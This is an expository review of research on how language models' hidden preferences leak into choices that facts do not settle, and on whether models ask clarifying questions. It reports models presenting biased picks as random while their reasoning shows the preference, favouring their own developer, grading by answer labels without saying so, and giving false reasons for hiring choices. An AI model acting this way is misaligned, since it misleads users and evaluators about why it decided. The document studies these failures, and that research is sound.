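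Nobody can tell whether preference decided a particular pick, because a random choice would also land on the favourite half the time. The researchers worked out the smallest number of misleading texts that could explain the totals. Suppose a model picks its preferred activity in 700 of 1,000 pairs. If every pick is either random or decided by preference, then 600 were random, 300 of which landed on the favourite, and preference decided the other 400. In general, if the favourite wins in a share p of pairs, preference decided a share of 2(p − 0.5).

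Now suppose that, of the 700 texts in which the favourite won, the model admits its preference in 50, warns about imperfect randomness in 150 and presents the pick as random in 500. The method gives the model the benefit of the doubt by assuming that preference decided all 200 picks in the first two groups. That still leaves 200 picks that preference decided but the model presented as random.

Even by this generous count, models rarely mentioned the influence in their reasoning and almost never in the reply the user sees. The researchers also found many examples in which a model gave a reason for choosing an activity in its reasoning, then presented the choice as random in its reply. Friends who read only the reply would believe the activity had been picked at random, as they had asked.

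The researchers call such leakage "covert", meaning that the text would mislead a reader who took it at face value. The word does not imply that a model knows what influenced it. A model may write that it is choosing at random and simply fail to do so, although that explanation is harder to accept when its reasoning and reply contradict each other.

### Estimates that leave room for judgement

In the Donation Bet, the user asks for the most accurate possible estimate of something hard to count, such as giraffes' spots. She adds that, under a bet with a friend, they will donate to a good cause if the estimate exceeds a threshold and to a bad one otherwise. A second version swaps the causes. The threshold is the model's median estimate when no bet is mentioned, so about half of its answers would normally fall on each side.

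The bias score is again 2(p − 0.5), where p is now the share of estimates that send money to the good cause. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 0.8, so around 90% of their estimates sent money to the good cause. GPT-5.6 had the lowest score among the leading models, 0.16, which corresponds to 58% of its estimates.

Claude Opus 4.6 was once estimating a number of giraffe spots, with the good cause assigned to answers below 40 million. In the summary of its reasoning, the estimate starts at 54 million and falls to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million, mostly because the model lowered the number of spots per giraffe from 450 to about 300. It repeatedly describes the estimate as honest. The request doesn't specify the number of spots per giraffe, and every figure is defensible, so the bias lies in when the model stopped revising. Qwen3.6, an open model from Alibaba, instead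 wrote in its reasoning that it should aim for the good side. A large share of the bias in Claude models came with reasoning that denied any influence, while Qwen3.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often admitted it.

In a discussion of *Value Leakage* on the AI Alignment Forum, a commenter, Jasmine, objected that the model may be accommodating the user, who has told it which answer she wants. *Value Leakage* had tested a version in which the estimate only decides whether the user or her friend picks the charity. Claude models leaned towards letting the user pick, though less strongly than towards the good cause. Bias was at or near its highest when the only consequence was that the user and her friend might have to run 200 metres naked. Consideration for the user explains that result at least as well as a moral value does. Treutlein agreed with Jasmine that it would be informative to test a version in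 which the user's wishes conflict with the model's likely values.

A small follow-up, *Counterfactual resampling to analyse model behaviour*, tries to measure the bet's influence on individual answers. It cuts a chain of thought partway through and has the model finish it 25 times under the original bet, 25 times with the causes swapped, and 25 times with no bet. If the swap no longer changes the result, the text so far has already determined which side the estimate will fall on. In Qwen3.5, the first fifth of the reasoning already carried 88% of the bias, usually before any estimate appeared. The bet had slightly less influence when the model denied being influenced than when it admitted it. This is evidence against the idea that the model hides the bet's effect specifically when there is one. The evidence covers 250 answers and 93,750 continuations, plus a smaller check on Qwen3.6.

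### Favouring the company that made the model

Three other tasks change only the name of a company. In AI Bubble, the user says she may invest in an AI company and asks how likely the AI boom is to collapse within five years. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic. GPT models showed no such bias towards OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed a slight bias against Google. The Claude models' reasoning often mentioned a conflict of interest but not its effect on the estimate.

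This result is less secure than the activity picks. Jasmine used a coding agent to reanalyse the published data for Claude Opus 4.8 and reported that the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI varied about fivefold among the three wordings of the question. The gap is highly significant for those three wordings alone, but not if one treats them as a sample of the ways a user might ask. Gemini 3.1 Pro also gave its lowest probability for Anthropic, so part of the gap may reflect how models see the company's prospects. The researchers conceded that three wordings are hardly better than one. They also pointed to AGI Tweet, where a tweet sceptical of language models tags a company and the user asks whether *any* company will reach human-level AI with them. The tag should make no difference to the answer, but the two Claude models with the clearest bias, Opus 4.7 and 4.8, were still more optimistic when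 the tagged company was Anthropic.

Job Offer gives the model more room to choose what to include. An engineer with an interesting job has an offer from another company that would pay him more and let him lead a small team, but the work is duller. He asks only for relevant research papers, with two-sentence summaries. All the Claude models described the research as more favourable to moving when the offer came from Anthropic than when he already worked at Anthropic. Claude Fable 5 cited a paper on how employees reshape their own jobs in 50% of replies when Anthropic made the offer, but in 15% when the engineer would be leaving Anthropic. Its summaries of the paper also differed, with one stressing a team leader's freedom to reshape a dull role and another stressing the limits of doing so.

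A reader who checked the citation would find a real paper and a reasonably fair summary, but would need to see the replies to other engineers to notice the pattern. Claude Fable 5 did mention a possible conflict of interest in about 55% of its replies when the offer came from Anthropic, whereas most of the other models mentioned one in under 1%.

Product names can have a similar effect when a model acts as a judge. In Agentic Grading, coding agents chose the best of four answers to each question. One model had written all four, and the file labelled them at random, so an unbiased judge would choose each label 25% of the time. On mathematical proofs, Anthropic's agent chose the label "Claude Opus 3" in 37% of cases and "GPT-4o" in 26%. OpenAI's agent favoured "GPT-4o" on chat questions but not on proofs. Both agents stopped favouring any label when the user told them to load only the questions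 and answers. In the 1,500 grading sessions that the researchers checked, no agent said that labels had played a part. Another experiment suggests that preferences can also affect effort. When a payment tool kept failing, models retried more often for some recipients than others, and Claude Opus 4.8's number of attempts correlated at 0.62 with how much it said it would like the donation.

The researchers warn against ranking models by these results. They developed most of the tasks by trying them on Claude models, which may make Claude look worse than other models, though they tried Choosing Activities on GPT-5.4 first. A model may also show no bias because it has no preference that could affect its answers. GPT models, for example, may be neutral about OpenAI's prospects because they don't favor OpenAI. The activity ratings partly solve this problem, because they show that a model rates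 the options differently before anyone tests whether the difference affects its choices.

### Value or habit of position?

A model can also give the same answer every time for reasons that have nothing to do with the content of the options. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, gave nine models 18 dilemmas with no rule to settle them, including trade-offs at work, and required a single letter, A or B. Models often favour a letter or a position, so experimenters usually present each option as A in half the runs and as B in the other half. Won and colleagues did this over 40 runs per dilemma and calculated how firmly each model committed itself:

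commitment = average over the dilemmas of 2 × |P − 0.5|

P is the share of runs in which the model picked a given option. A model that always picks the same option on every dilemma scores 1, and one that splits evenly scores 0.

On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B in all 20 runs with the options in one order and in all 20 with the order reversed. It therefore picked each option half the time and scored 0, as if it had no preference between them. Claude Fable 5 changed its letter when the options swapped places, and picked the same option in 93% of runs. Averaging over both orders cancels out a bias toward one letter, but a score of 0 can then mean either that the model has this bias or that it is neutral between the options.

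Won and colleagues suggest also reporting the share of dilemmas on which the letter a model usually picks is the same in both orders of the options. An indifferent model would do this on about 34% of dilemmas by chance. Claude Sonnet 5 did so on 9 of 18, which chance could still explain. Claude Opus 4.8 did so on 11, and DeepSeek V4 Flash on all 18. DeepSeek's commitment score was 0.06, which is lower than the score of about 0.13 expected from an indifferent model, because 40 tosses of a fair coin per dilemma rarely split exactly evenly.

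The result also depended on how the researchers accessed the model. They compared a ready-made program that returned only a letter, direct access through the developer's API, and access with reasoning turned on.

| Model | Measure | Ready-made program | Direct access | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Commitment | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| | Same letter in both orders | 61% | 39% | 22% |
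| Claude Sonnet 5 | Commitment | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| | Same letter in both orders | 50% | 28% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Commitment | 0.06 | – | 0.63 |
| | Same letter in both orders | 100% | – | 22% |

An audit that used only the first column would have called DeepSeek neutral. The last column is more informative, but Won and colleagues do not present it as any model's true values, and the exact figures may not carry over to other languages because the dilemmas were in Korean. Some disagreements between models are more robust. If one model sides with the first option and another with the second, however the options are lettered, a habit of picking a particular letter can't explain the difference. Context changed the result in the Donation Bet too. Adding the instructions from Anthropic's own chat app often greatly reduced the bias of Claude models.

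The same problem affects a correlation of zero in Choosing Activities. If the order was random, a model that always named the first activity would select each one in about half of its pairs, and its picks would show no correlation with its ratings. A correlation of zero therefore shows that preferences did not drive the picks, but not that the picks were random.

Multiple-choice surveys of models' values have shown similar problems for longer. Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, put survey questions to ten open models and then reversed the order of the option labels, replaced letters with numbers, or changed the style of the prompt. None of these changes alters the question, but the answers shifted considerably, whether the researchers read them from the probability of a letter, the probability of the whole option, or the text the model wrote.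 An earlier study, *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024), found large models relatively consistent across paraphrases of a question. Both findings can hold, because a model may handle paraphrases well and still be sensitive to labels and order.

Shen and colleagues point out that a method that gave every option the same probability would be perfectly stable but reveal nothing. They therefore checked whether survey answers predicted what a model would recommend in a concrete situation. For example, they paired a question about the importance of family with a story in which someone's spouse proposes that their elderly parents move in. The survey answers predicted the preferred actions only weakly.

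By these standards, the activity picks are better evidence of a preference. The ratings came from separate conversations, and they predicted picks among activities that appeared in many different pairs. A single forced choice between A and B is much weaker evidence until someone repeats it with the letters swapped and the question reworded. For the user, though, a bias toward one position can do as much damage as a value. A student may lose the scholarship only because the clerk listed them second.

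### Equally qualified job candidates

Hiring experiments apply the same method to a decision with higher stakes. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) started from 186 real job advertisements and had models write a CV that met each job's requirements. They made a second version with the same qualifications in different words, then added signals of race and gender, such as a name or an award from a professional association for a particular group. The qualifications give no reason to prefer either candidate, however each one is weighted, so the choice is more like naming a story's cat than weighing merit against need. The models could decline to choose, which Castleman and colleagues count as the correct answer.

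Most of the nine models declined to choose less than 90% of the time. On software jobs, the rate ranged from 18% for the small Llama 3.1 8B to 98% for GPT-5 and 99% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When models did choose, they sometimes acknowledged that the candidates were equal and then gave a false reason for the choice, such as better formatting when the formatting was similar. A manager would take this for a small but real advantage. This resembles the normative smuggling that Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe, except that here even the stated criterion is false.

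A model that often declines to choose between candidates may not be able to recognise when they are equal. Llama 3.3 70B declined on 96% of the equal pairs for software jobs. But when one candidate had a single extra relevant qualification, it chose the better one only 44% to 50% of the time, and nearly all its errors were declines. Claude Sonnet 4 did well on both tests, declining on 95% of the equal pairs and choosing the better candidate in 87% to 93% of the unequal ones.

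Many employers need the model to choose a candidate, so Castleman and colleagues also removed the option to decline. A model with no preference would then pick each group in about half of its comparisons. Several models picked white men least often, though the size and sometimes the direction of the gap varied by job, and GPT-5 showed almost no difference. The researchers suggest that developers may have overcorrected for earlier biases. *Value Leakage* cites as its closest precedent a 2025 experiment by Karvonen and Marks, in which models favoured women and Black candidates in realistic hiring tasks without mentioning it in their reasoning.

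The direction of these preferences has changed over time. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tests 14 models, each on 24,024 pairs of applications that differ only in the candidate's name. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men by 1.92 percentage points. Every model from 2024 or later with complete results on gender either favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points, or showed no clear gap. The racial gap also reversed. Moving to a newer model with the same prompt could therefore have changed which of two equal candidates was more likely to succeed.

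Other studies mostly agree about gender, though their figures are hard to compare. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that women were 14.46% more likely to be hired than otherwise identical men. This is a relative difference, so if the models hired 50 of every 100 men, they would hire about 57 of every 100 women. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study of hiring in Japan, describes an earlier test in which seven of ten models were biased against men in at least one industry. It also notes a contrary result and suggests that the wording of the job advertisement may affect which gender is favored. *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (2025) finds that newer models are less biased on gender and race, but that bias related to educational background persists. Educational bias is harder to classify as an error, because some employers would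 defend a preference for prestigious universities as a hiring criterion.

The format of the request can matter as much as the model. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) used CVs without names that still contained subtle cultural cues to ethnicity and gender. When models scored the candidates and drew up a shortlist, CVs with male cues ranked higher in all four ethnic groups, by 0.79 to 1.15 places. When models compared two candidates at a time, male cues helped Chinese and Caucasian candidates but hurt Indian and Malay ones. An employer who chose between these formats for convenience would probably not know that the choice also changed how gender affected the results.

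## Whether models notice a gap and ask

An employer can't correct for a model's preference between two equal candidates if she doesn't know about it, but she could make the choice herself if the model told her that her request left it open. To do that, a model has to recognise that something is missing from a request, work out what it is, and ask the user about it. For example, the answer to "Who played Annie?" depends on whether the user means the 1982, 1999 or 2014 version of the film, so a model has to notice that the version is missing and ask which one she means. A model can have one of these three abilities without the others, and most experiments measure only one or two.

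### Recognising ambiguity and answering anyway

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, compared models' ability to recognise ambiguity with their tendency to ask about it. They drew 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a set of real search questions for which annotators had listed the plausible readings. Of these, 575 were ambiguous, averaging about four readings each. In one test, ten models had to say whether each question was ambiguous. In another, they answered the same questions, and a judge model recorded whether each reply contained an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question.

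Most models labelled many of the ambiguous questions correctly, often 60% to 80%. When they had to respond, they typically answered more than 95% of the time and almost never refused. The Claude models asked clarifying questions most often, but in at most about 5% of their replies to ambiguous questions. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages made the answers more accurate and clarifying questions even rarer.

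The contrast is less sharp than these figures suggest. In the second test, the models were told to answer directly, so they may sometimes have stayed silent because they were following that instruction. Most models also called many clear questions ambiguous, while GPT-4 tended to make the opposite error, labelling about 90% of the clear questions correctly but only 15% to 27% of the ambiguous ones. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not hold for current ones.

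A model that often mistakes clear questions for ambiguous ones would ask many needless questions if it acted on its judgements. Suppose it flags 70% of ambiguous questions and 50% of clear ones, and asks for clarification whenever it flags one. If one question in ten is ambiguous, then out of every 1,000 users, 70 would get a useful clarifying question and 450 would get a needless one. A model this poor at recognising ambiguity would have good reason to ask less often, but the experiment does not show that this is why the models did not ask.

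### An unclear question or an unknown answer?

A developer can't detect gaps in a request from the model's output probabilities alone. Probability spread over several answers indicates uncertainty, but it doesn't show whether the question is incomplete or the model lacks knowledge.

Suppose a model gives three actresses probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25% for "Who played Annie?" It might give the same figures to three candidates for the mayor of a small village in 1931, because it has read little about the village. In both cases, the probability of an answer is a sum over the possible readings of the question:

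P(answer) = Σ P(reading) × P(answer | reading)

In the Annie example, the model may know who starred in each version and be unsure only which version the user means. In the mayor example, the question has only one reading, and the model doesn't know the answer. The sums are identical in both examples, and so is their entropy, about 1.56 bits, but the right response differs. The user can say which film she means, but asking her who the mayor was would be pointless, since that is what she wants to know.

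A developer can separate the two cases by rewording the question to specify one reading. "Who played Annie in the 1982 film?" should concentrate the probability on one name, while no rewording would help with the question about the mayor. But someone has to list the possible readings first, which requires knowing what is missing. The probabilities can also mislead. A model may seem uncertain because it splits the probability between "Bengaluru" and "Bangalore", which are names for the same city. It may also seem certain because it always settles on the same reading, as in Richter and Papadakis's programming exercises.

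Some models may confuse their own ignorance with ambiguity. The models in Su and Cardie's study answered 54% of the clear questions correctly on average without the Wikipedia passages and 67% with them. With the passages, they also generally became better at labelling clear questions as clear, but not at recognising ambiguous ones. Confusing ignorance with ambiguity could explain this pattern, but Su and Cardie suggest instead that models treat the passages as a sign that the question has an answer, whether or not it is ambiguous.

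### Knowing which piece is missing

*QuestBench*, the source of the problem about Janet's eggs, tests whether a model can identify the one fact that would make a problem solvable. The model chooses a question from a list instead of writing its own. Some problems are school mathematics, written in words or as equations. In the logic problems, the model gets rules and facts about a woman named Alice and must work out whether she has another trait. In the planning problems, it must find the shortest way to rearrange a set of blocks without knowing exactly how they are stacked. Some planning problems already give enough information to solve them, and the right choice is then that no question is needed.

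| Model | Equations | Word problems | Logic | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 98% | 91% | 50% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 97% | 85% | 37% | 47% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95% | 91% | 30% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 87% | 27% | 24% |

Li and colleagues ran these tests between June 2024 and March 2025. They suspect that the mathematics problems were easier because they average only three or four variables, while the logic and planning problems average about 40. An ordinary search program, searching up to ten steps deep, found the right question in 99.8% of the logic problems and 94% of the planning problems.

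To check whether the problems were too hard, the researchers kept only those that a model could solve when given the missing fact. Planning scores rose (Gemini's went from 47% to 54%), but logic scores barely changed. A model may therefore be able to use a fact without being able to identify it as missing.

A list of questions also hints that something may be missing. In a separate test, Li and colleagues mixed complete and incomplete problems and told the models to answer "not sure" when a problem was incomplete. Of the planning problems, 41.8% were incomplete, but Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking answered "not sure" to only 1.4% of all the planning problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 4.6% and GPT-4o to 0.7%. The correlation between noticing a gap and identifying it was weak, at 0.09 for logic, 0.11 for planning and just under 0.3 for mathematics.

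In August 2026, Huang, Zhang and colleagues extended the *QuestBench* method to problems that lack several facts, and tested newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Their 5,251 problems cover mathematics, logic, gene regulation, clinical guidelines and the guessing game Twenty Questions. Suppose a player knows only that an animal is a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. She can tell all four apart by asking whether it has gills, whether it lays eggs and whether it has feathers. If it is a shark, the question about gills is enough, but she can't know that in advance.

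The equation problems had become almost too easy for these models, even with several values missing, so the researchers had to write harder ones, but the logic problems remained difficult. The models wrongly said that nothing was missing in only 0.6% of the incomplete logic problems, although a model that always reported a gap would never make this mistake. They were much worse at judging how many facts were missing. When two were missing, they guessed too few about four times as often as too many. No model picked exactly the right set of facts in more than 40% of problems with two missing facts, or 20% with three. Telling the models how many facts to look for helped only a little. They could solve the problems once they had all the facts, so their difficulty was in working out what to ask.

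A poor first question did little harm if the second was better. Huang, Zhang and colleagues compared runs in which the first question asked for a necessary fact with runs in which only the second did. For 12 of 14 models, the shares of runs that ended with enough information differed by no more than five percentage points. Models that mentioned the necessary facts in their written reasoning before the first question were more likely to get enough information, while general remarks that something was missing had almost no connection with success.

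The order of the questions also matters when one answer determines what to ask next. In the clinical problems, for instance, the right examination for pelvic pain depends on whether the pain is acute or chronic. Models that asked in the wrong order reached fewer correct conclusions, even when they collected every fact they needed.

### Reasoning models and declining to answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets of questions that a model should not answer definitively, for example because the question is underspecified, rests on a false premise or has no known answer. Larger models did little better than smaller ones. Training models to reason at length before answering reduced the rate at which they abstained by 24% on average. The rate fell even in mathematics and science, the subjects on which developers train these models most directly.

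The average covers several kinds of question, so it doesn't show the effect of reasoning training on underdetermined requests specifically. Abstaining also differs from asking. A reply of "I can't tell" would earn no credit on *QuestBench* because it doesn't identify the missing information.

Some reasoning models may also detect a gap without reporting it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) concludes that these models internally recognize whether a problem is solvable but often do not abstain when it is not. If so, better detection alone would not make models ask.

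### When current agents ask

In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested nine recent models as web-browsing agents on 74 tasks with requirements that a program or another model could check. The agent had to find information in 38 tasks and take an action, such as sending an email or booking a place to stay, in the other 36. A separate model, GPT-5.6-terra, played users with 44 different profiles, including experts, students and retired people. It rewrote each instruction in the user's own words, sometimes leaving out requirements or adding new ones, and answered the agent's questions. The agent could ask up to five questions and saw only the conversation. For comparison, each agent also did every task with the original instruction.

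The first four columns of figures give the percentage of runs in which the agent asked at least one question. The last two give the total number of questions and the share that were about a requirement the user had left out.

| Model | Information, reworded | Information, original | Action, reworded | Action, original | Questions | About an omitted requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 23.0 | 21.1 | 53.5 | 25.0 | 158 | 15% |
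| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.8 | 7.9 | 49.3 | 27.8 | 122 | 27% |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6 | 5.3 | 40.3 | 25.0 | 96 | 21% |
| Kimi K3 | 4.6 | 2.6 | 22.9 | 8.3 | 55 | 36% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 3.3 | 0.0 | 27.1 | 13.9 | 64 | 23% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 3.3 | 5.3 | 16.7 | 8.3 | 31 | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.0 | 2.6 | 31.2 | 16.7 | 65 | 42% |
| Grok 4.6 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 9 | 33% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.4 | 0.0 | 9 | 33% |

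The users left out requirements mostly on information tasks, yet only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 asked in more than 5% of those runs. GPT-6 Astra asked almost as often when it had the original instruction. That comparison rests on only 38 runs with original instructions, but it gives little sign that missing requirements prompted its questions.

Agents asked much more often before taking an action, though many of these questions followed from the user's own words. Agents asked a question in 78% of runs when the user had asked to review something first, mostly to confirm, compared with 16% when the user simply told them to act.

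Of the 609 questions from all nine models, 24% concerned a requirement the user had omitted, 53% concerned one she had already stated, and 23% concerned no requirement at all. Models that asked more questions did not always ask more about omitted requirements. GPT-6 Astra's 158 questions included about 24 on omitted requirements, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's 65 included about 27. Some questions about stated requirements are still useful, for example to confirm a price before sending an offer. Stated requirements were also far more common than omitted ones, so an agent that picked a requirement at random would usually have asked about one the user had mentioned.

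These shares are approximate because GPT-5.6-terra judged what the user had said. Two people checked a sample of its labels and agreed with 88% and 85% of them, but much of that agreement could be due to chance, since the right label was nearly always "stated".

Li, Cao and colleagues also reran GPT-6 Astra with a rule that it must ask at least one question before acting. On reworded requests, the average share of requirements it met barely changed (43.4% to 42.1%). On action tasks with the original instructions, the share fell from 58% to 47% because the simulated users invented constraints. In the earlier main experiment, an agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users answered 2025 or 2026, but the website had data only for 2024, and all four runs failed. A real traveller would know when she was travelling, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well asking questions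 works with real users.

Even perfect questions would have recovered only part of the lost points. Among the runs that scored lower than runs of the same task with the original instruction, 17.1% lost points only on requirements the user had never mentioned. In 59.9%, the agent acted on what the user had said and still got something wrong. When agents did ask about an omitted requirement, they went on to meet it in 14 of 20 cases on action tasks but only 10 of 33 on information tasks.

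### What real users leave out

In *What Users Leave Unsaid*, Choi, Son and colleagues (2026) studied 653 questions that people had posted on Korean online forums, each with at least one picture. One person posted a photo of a ceiling fitting and asked how to remove "this". Another asked whether there were more baby dragons than the three shown, without naming the game. The researchers had GPT-5.1 rewrite every question to spell out the missing information, and people checked the rewrites.

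Rewriting the questions raised the scores of six models by 8 to 22 points out of 100. GPT-5 went from 48.0 to 57.6 without web search, and the much smaller GPT-5 Nano went from 21.2 to 43.0. Search helped GPT-5 less than rewriting did, raising its score on the original questions to about 55.6.

These gains probably overstate how much of the missing information only the user could have supplied. The rewriting described the picture in words, and GPT-5.1 looked up names such as the title of the dragon game, which left the other models less to work out. Forum members had also answered the original questions, and a reader who knew the game could recognise it from the picture without asking.

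The benchmark can't show how often people leave things out, because the researchers kept fewer than 1% of the 86,052 posts they started with and removed those that were easy for strong models. It also scored only the content of the answers, so a model would have gained no points for asking a sensible question.

### How people handle unclear instructions

People don't always ask either. Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025), in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, analysed 100 conversations from a building task in Minecraft. One player, the architect, could see the target structure and told another, the builder, which coloured blocks to place. The players asked 182 clarifying questions, mostly about details the instructions left out, such as a block's colour or orientation. They hardly ever asked about an ambiguous reference, such as "the red end" of a row with red blocks at both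 ends.

The researchers then gave several open models the conversation up to such a point. The conversations contained 16 ambiguous references to objects in the game, and the human builders had asked about none of them when they came up. Llama 3.3 70B asked relevant questions about five, though its instructions required it to include a question if anything was potentially unclear. Models also asked more questions when they reasoned first. Llama 2 13B asked 276 questions without a reasoning prompt and 327 after seeing a worked example of reasoning. This seems to conflict with the *AbstentionBench* result, but here the prompt required questions, and the count includes irrelevant ones.

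Many of the ambiguous references needed no clarification. An architect who says "that's great" could mean the last block or the whole tower, but the difference does not matter. In other cases the builders guessed, placed the blocks and asked "like that?" One builder guessed wrong about "the previous one", and the architect had to explain that it did not mean the block the builder had just placed.

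Guessing works well in this game because the architect can see a misplaced block at once, and the block is easy to remove. A wrongly guessed scholarship criterion is much harder to spot.

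## Training incentives and developers' rules on asking

Some researchers suspect that training leads language models to answer when they could ask. The people who rate a model's replies often do so before the conversation continues, so they don't see whether the user objects to a wrong guess. In the Minecraft game, by contrast, a builder who guesses wrong finds out as soon as the architect objects.

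### How rating single replies can favour an answer

Suppose a model in training produces two replies to the clerk's question about the scholarship. One is "Student A, who has the better grades." The other is "Does the fund put grades or need first?" A rater sees both and marks the better one. The first reply looks complete, but the value of the second depends on the clerk's answer and the model's next reply, which the rater doesn't see. A rater who thinks grades should decide, or who has no view, may well prefer the first.

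Developers collect many such comparisons and commonly use them to train a reward model, which predicts what raters will prefer. They then adjust the chat model towards replies that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. In the standard idealised version of this training, the odds of giving one reply instead of another change as follows:

odds after = odds before × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

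Here p is the share of raters who prefer the first reply, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the model answers four times as often as it asks, and 60% of raters prefer the answer. With β = 1, the odds of answering rise from 4 to 6, and the model asks in 14% of cases. With β = 0.1, a common setting, the odds rise to about 231, and it asks in 0.4% of cases. A modest majority of raters can therefore almost eliminate a behaviour. Real training does not fully reach this ideal, so the actual effect may be much smaller.

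### Judging a question by what follows

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, proposed a different way to collect preference judgements. The rater answers the model's clarifying question, sees the final answer, and then decides which reply was better. Several raters who interpret the request differently do this, and the preferred reply is the one that gives the most raters the answer they wanted. If a question and a direct answer do equally well, the direct answer is preferred, which discourages needless questions.

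The researchers tried this with simulated users and three small open models. They tested the models on 1,960 search questions, 1,172 of them ambiguous, with an average of 3.7 accepted answers each. The scores below are F1 scores from 0 to 100, which rise when a model finds more of the accepted answers and fall when it gives more wrong ones.

| How the model was trained | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
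|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, no preference training | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, questions judged on their own | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, questions judged by the final answer | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Asks or answers, judged by the final answer | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Judging questions by the final answer they led to raised scores by 4.4 to 5.6 points over judging the questions alone. Both methods compared one question with another, so the result shows that a judge who sees only the question is worse at recognising a useful one, not that raters prefer answers to questions. Zhang and colleagues only "speculate" that such a preference explains why models rarely ask.

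The last row is more relevant because its training compared questions with direct answers. Before training, the three models asked questions roughly 12%, 40% and 43% of the time; afterwards, they did so 56%, 57% and 61% of the time. Preference training can evidently make a model ask more. The researchers did not repeat the training with judgements of single replies, so they could not tell whether such judgements make a model ask less.

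The models also learned more about asking clarifying questions than about when to ask them. Llama 2's decisions about whether to ask matched human labels of question ambiguity 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random decisions at the same rate of asking. Always asking would have matched about 60%.

The simulated users may have made the clarifying questions look more useful than they are, because they knew the answer they were looking for and a real user does not. The researchers discarded replies that contained the answer, but a reply can strongly hint at an answer without naming it. Scores rose even on questions with only one accepted answer, from 25.4 to 38.3 for Llama 2. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that clarifying questions help models find correct answers in general, but hints could also explain the gain.

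Their method covers a single question and reply, and newer training methods extend the idea to longer conversations. More researchers have blamed training for models' failure to ask than have tested that explanation. Su and Cardie, who found that models often recognise ambiguity but rarely ask about it, also blame training that rewards whatever raters find helpful. This too is an inference, because they tested finished models and did not compare them with versions trained on other rewards.

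### Tests that give no credit for asking

Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that most benchmarks reward guessing. A correct answer usually earns one point, while a wrong answer, "I don't know" or a request for clarification earns nothing, so guessing never lowers the score. A model with a 30% chance of being right on each of 100 questions can expect 30 points if it guesses every time and none if it always says "I don't know".

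Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for "I don't know". One of them, SWE-bench, checks whether a program passes tests, so a coding agent that stops to ask what the program should do gets no credit. In the tenth, WildBench, a model grades each reply from 1 to 10, but under its rubric an admission of ignorance may still score lower than a fair answer with invented details.

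OpenAI's blog post about the research, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), gives results for two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last column below adds the score each model would get if one point were deducted for each wrong answer.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Points per 100 questions, no penalty | Points per 100 questions, errors cost 1 |
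|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 |

The older o4-mini leads only if errors are almost free. Any penalty above about 0.04 points reverses the ranking.

If the penalty for a wrong answer is L points, a model gains by answering only when its chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L). A penalty of 1 sets the threshold at 50%, and a penalty of 3 sets it at 75%. (The 2025 preprint pairs 75% with a penalty of 2, which contradicts its own formula.) Some schools have long used such penalties in examinations and told students about them.

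In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) propose that benchmarks also tell models the scoring rule. They added the rule to 4,326 SimpleQA questions and tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models declined more often when the rule set larger penalties for errors, but not often enough. With penalties equivalent to 3 and 9 points, all four scored below the zero that a model would get by declining every question.

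The scoring argument is mathematically sound, but it shows only which strategy earns the most points. Kalai and colleagues add that developers use benchmark scores to select training data and methods, and that the incentive therefore affects the models themselves. That is plausible, but they did not train one model under two scoring rules to measure the effect. Their example shows that the incentive has limits, since OpenAI released GPT-5-thinking-mini even though it declined half the questions and scored slightly lower than its predecessor.

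The argument also does not fully cover underdetermined requests. It concerns questions whose answer the model may not know, and the 2025 preprint explicitly excludes errors that depend on context outside the prompt. In its example, a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, but gets an answer about mobile phones. The two problems can overlap. When the researchers asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, each gave a different wrong expansion. ChatGPT noted that the meaning depends on context, but then offered an invented phrase as one of the most common meanings instead of asking where the user had seen the letters.

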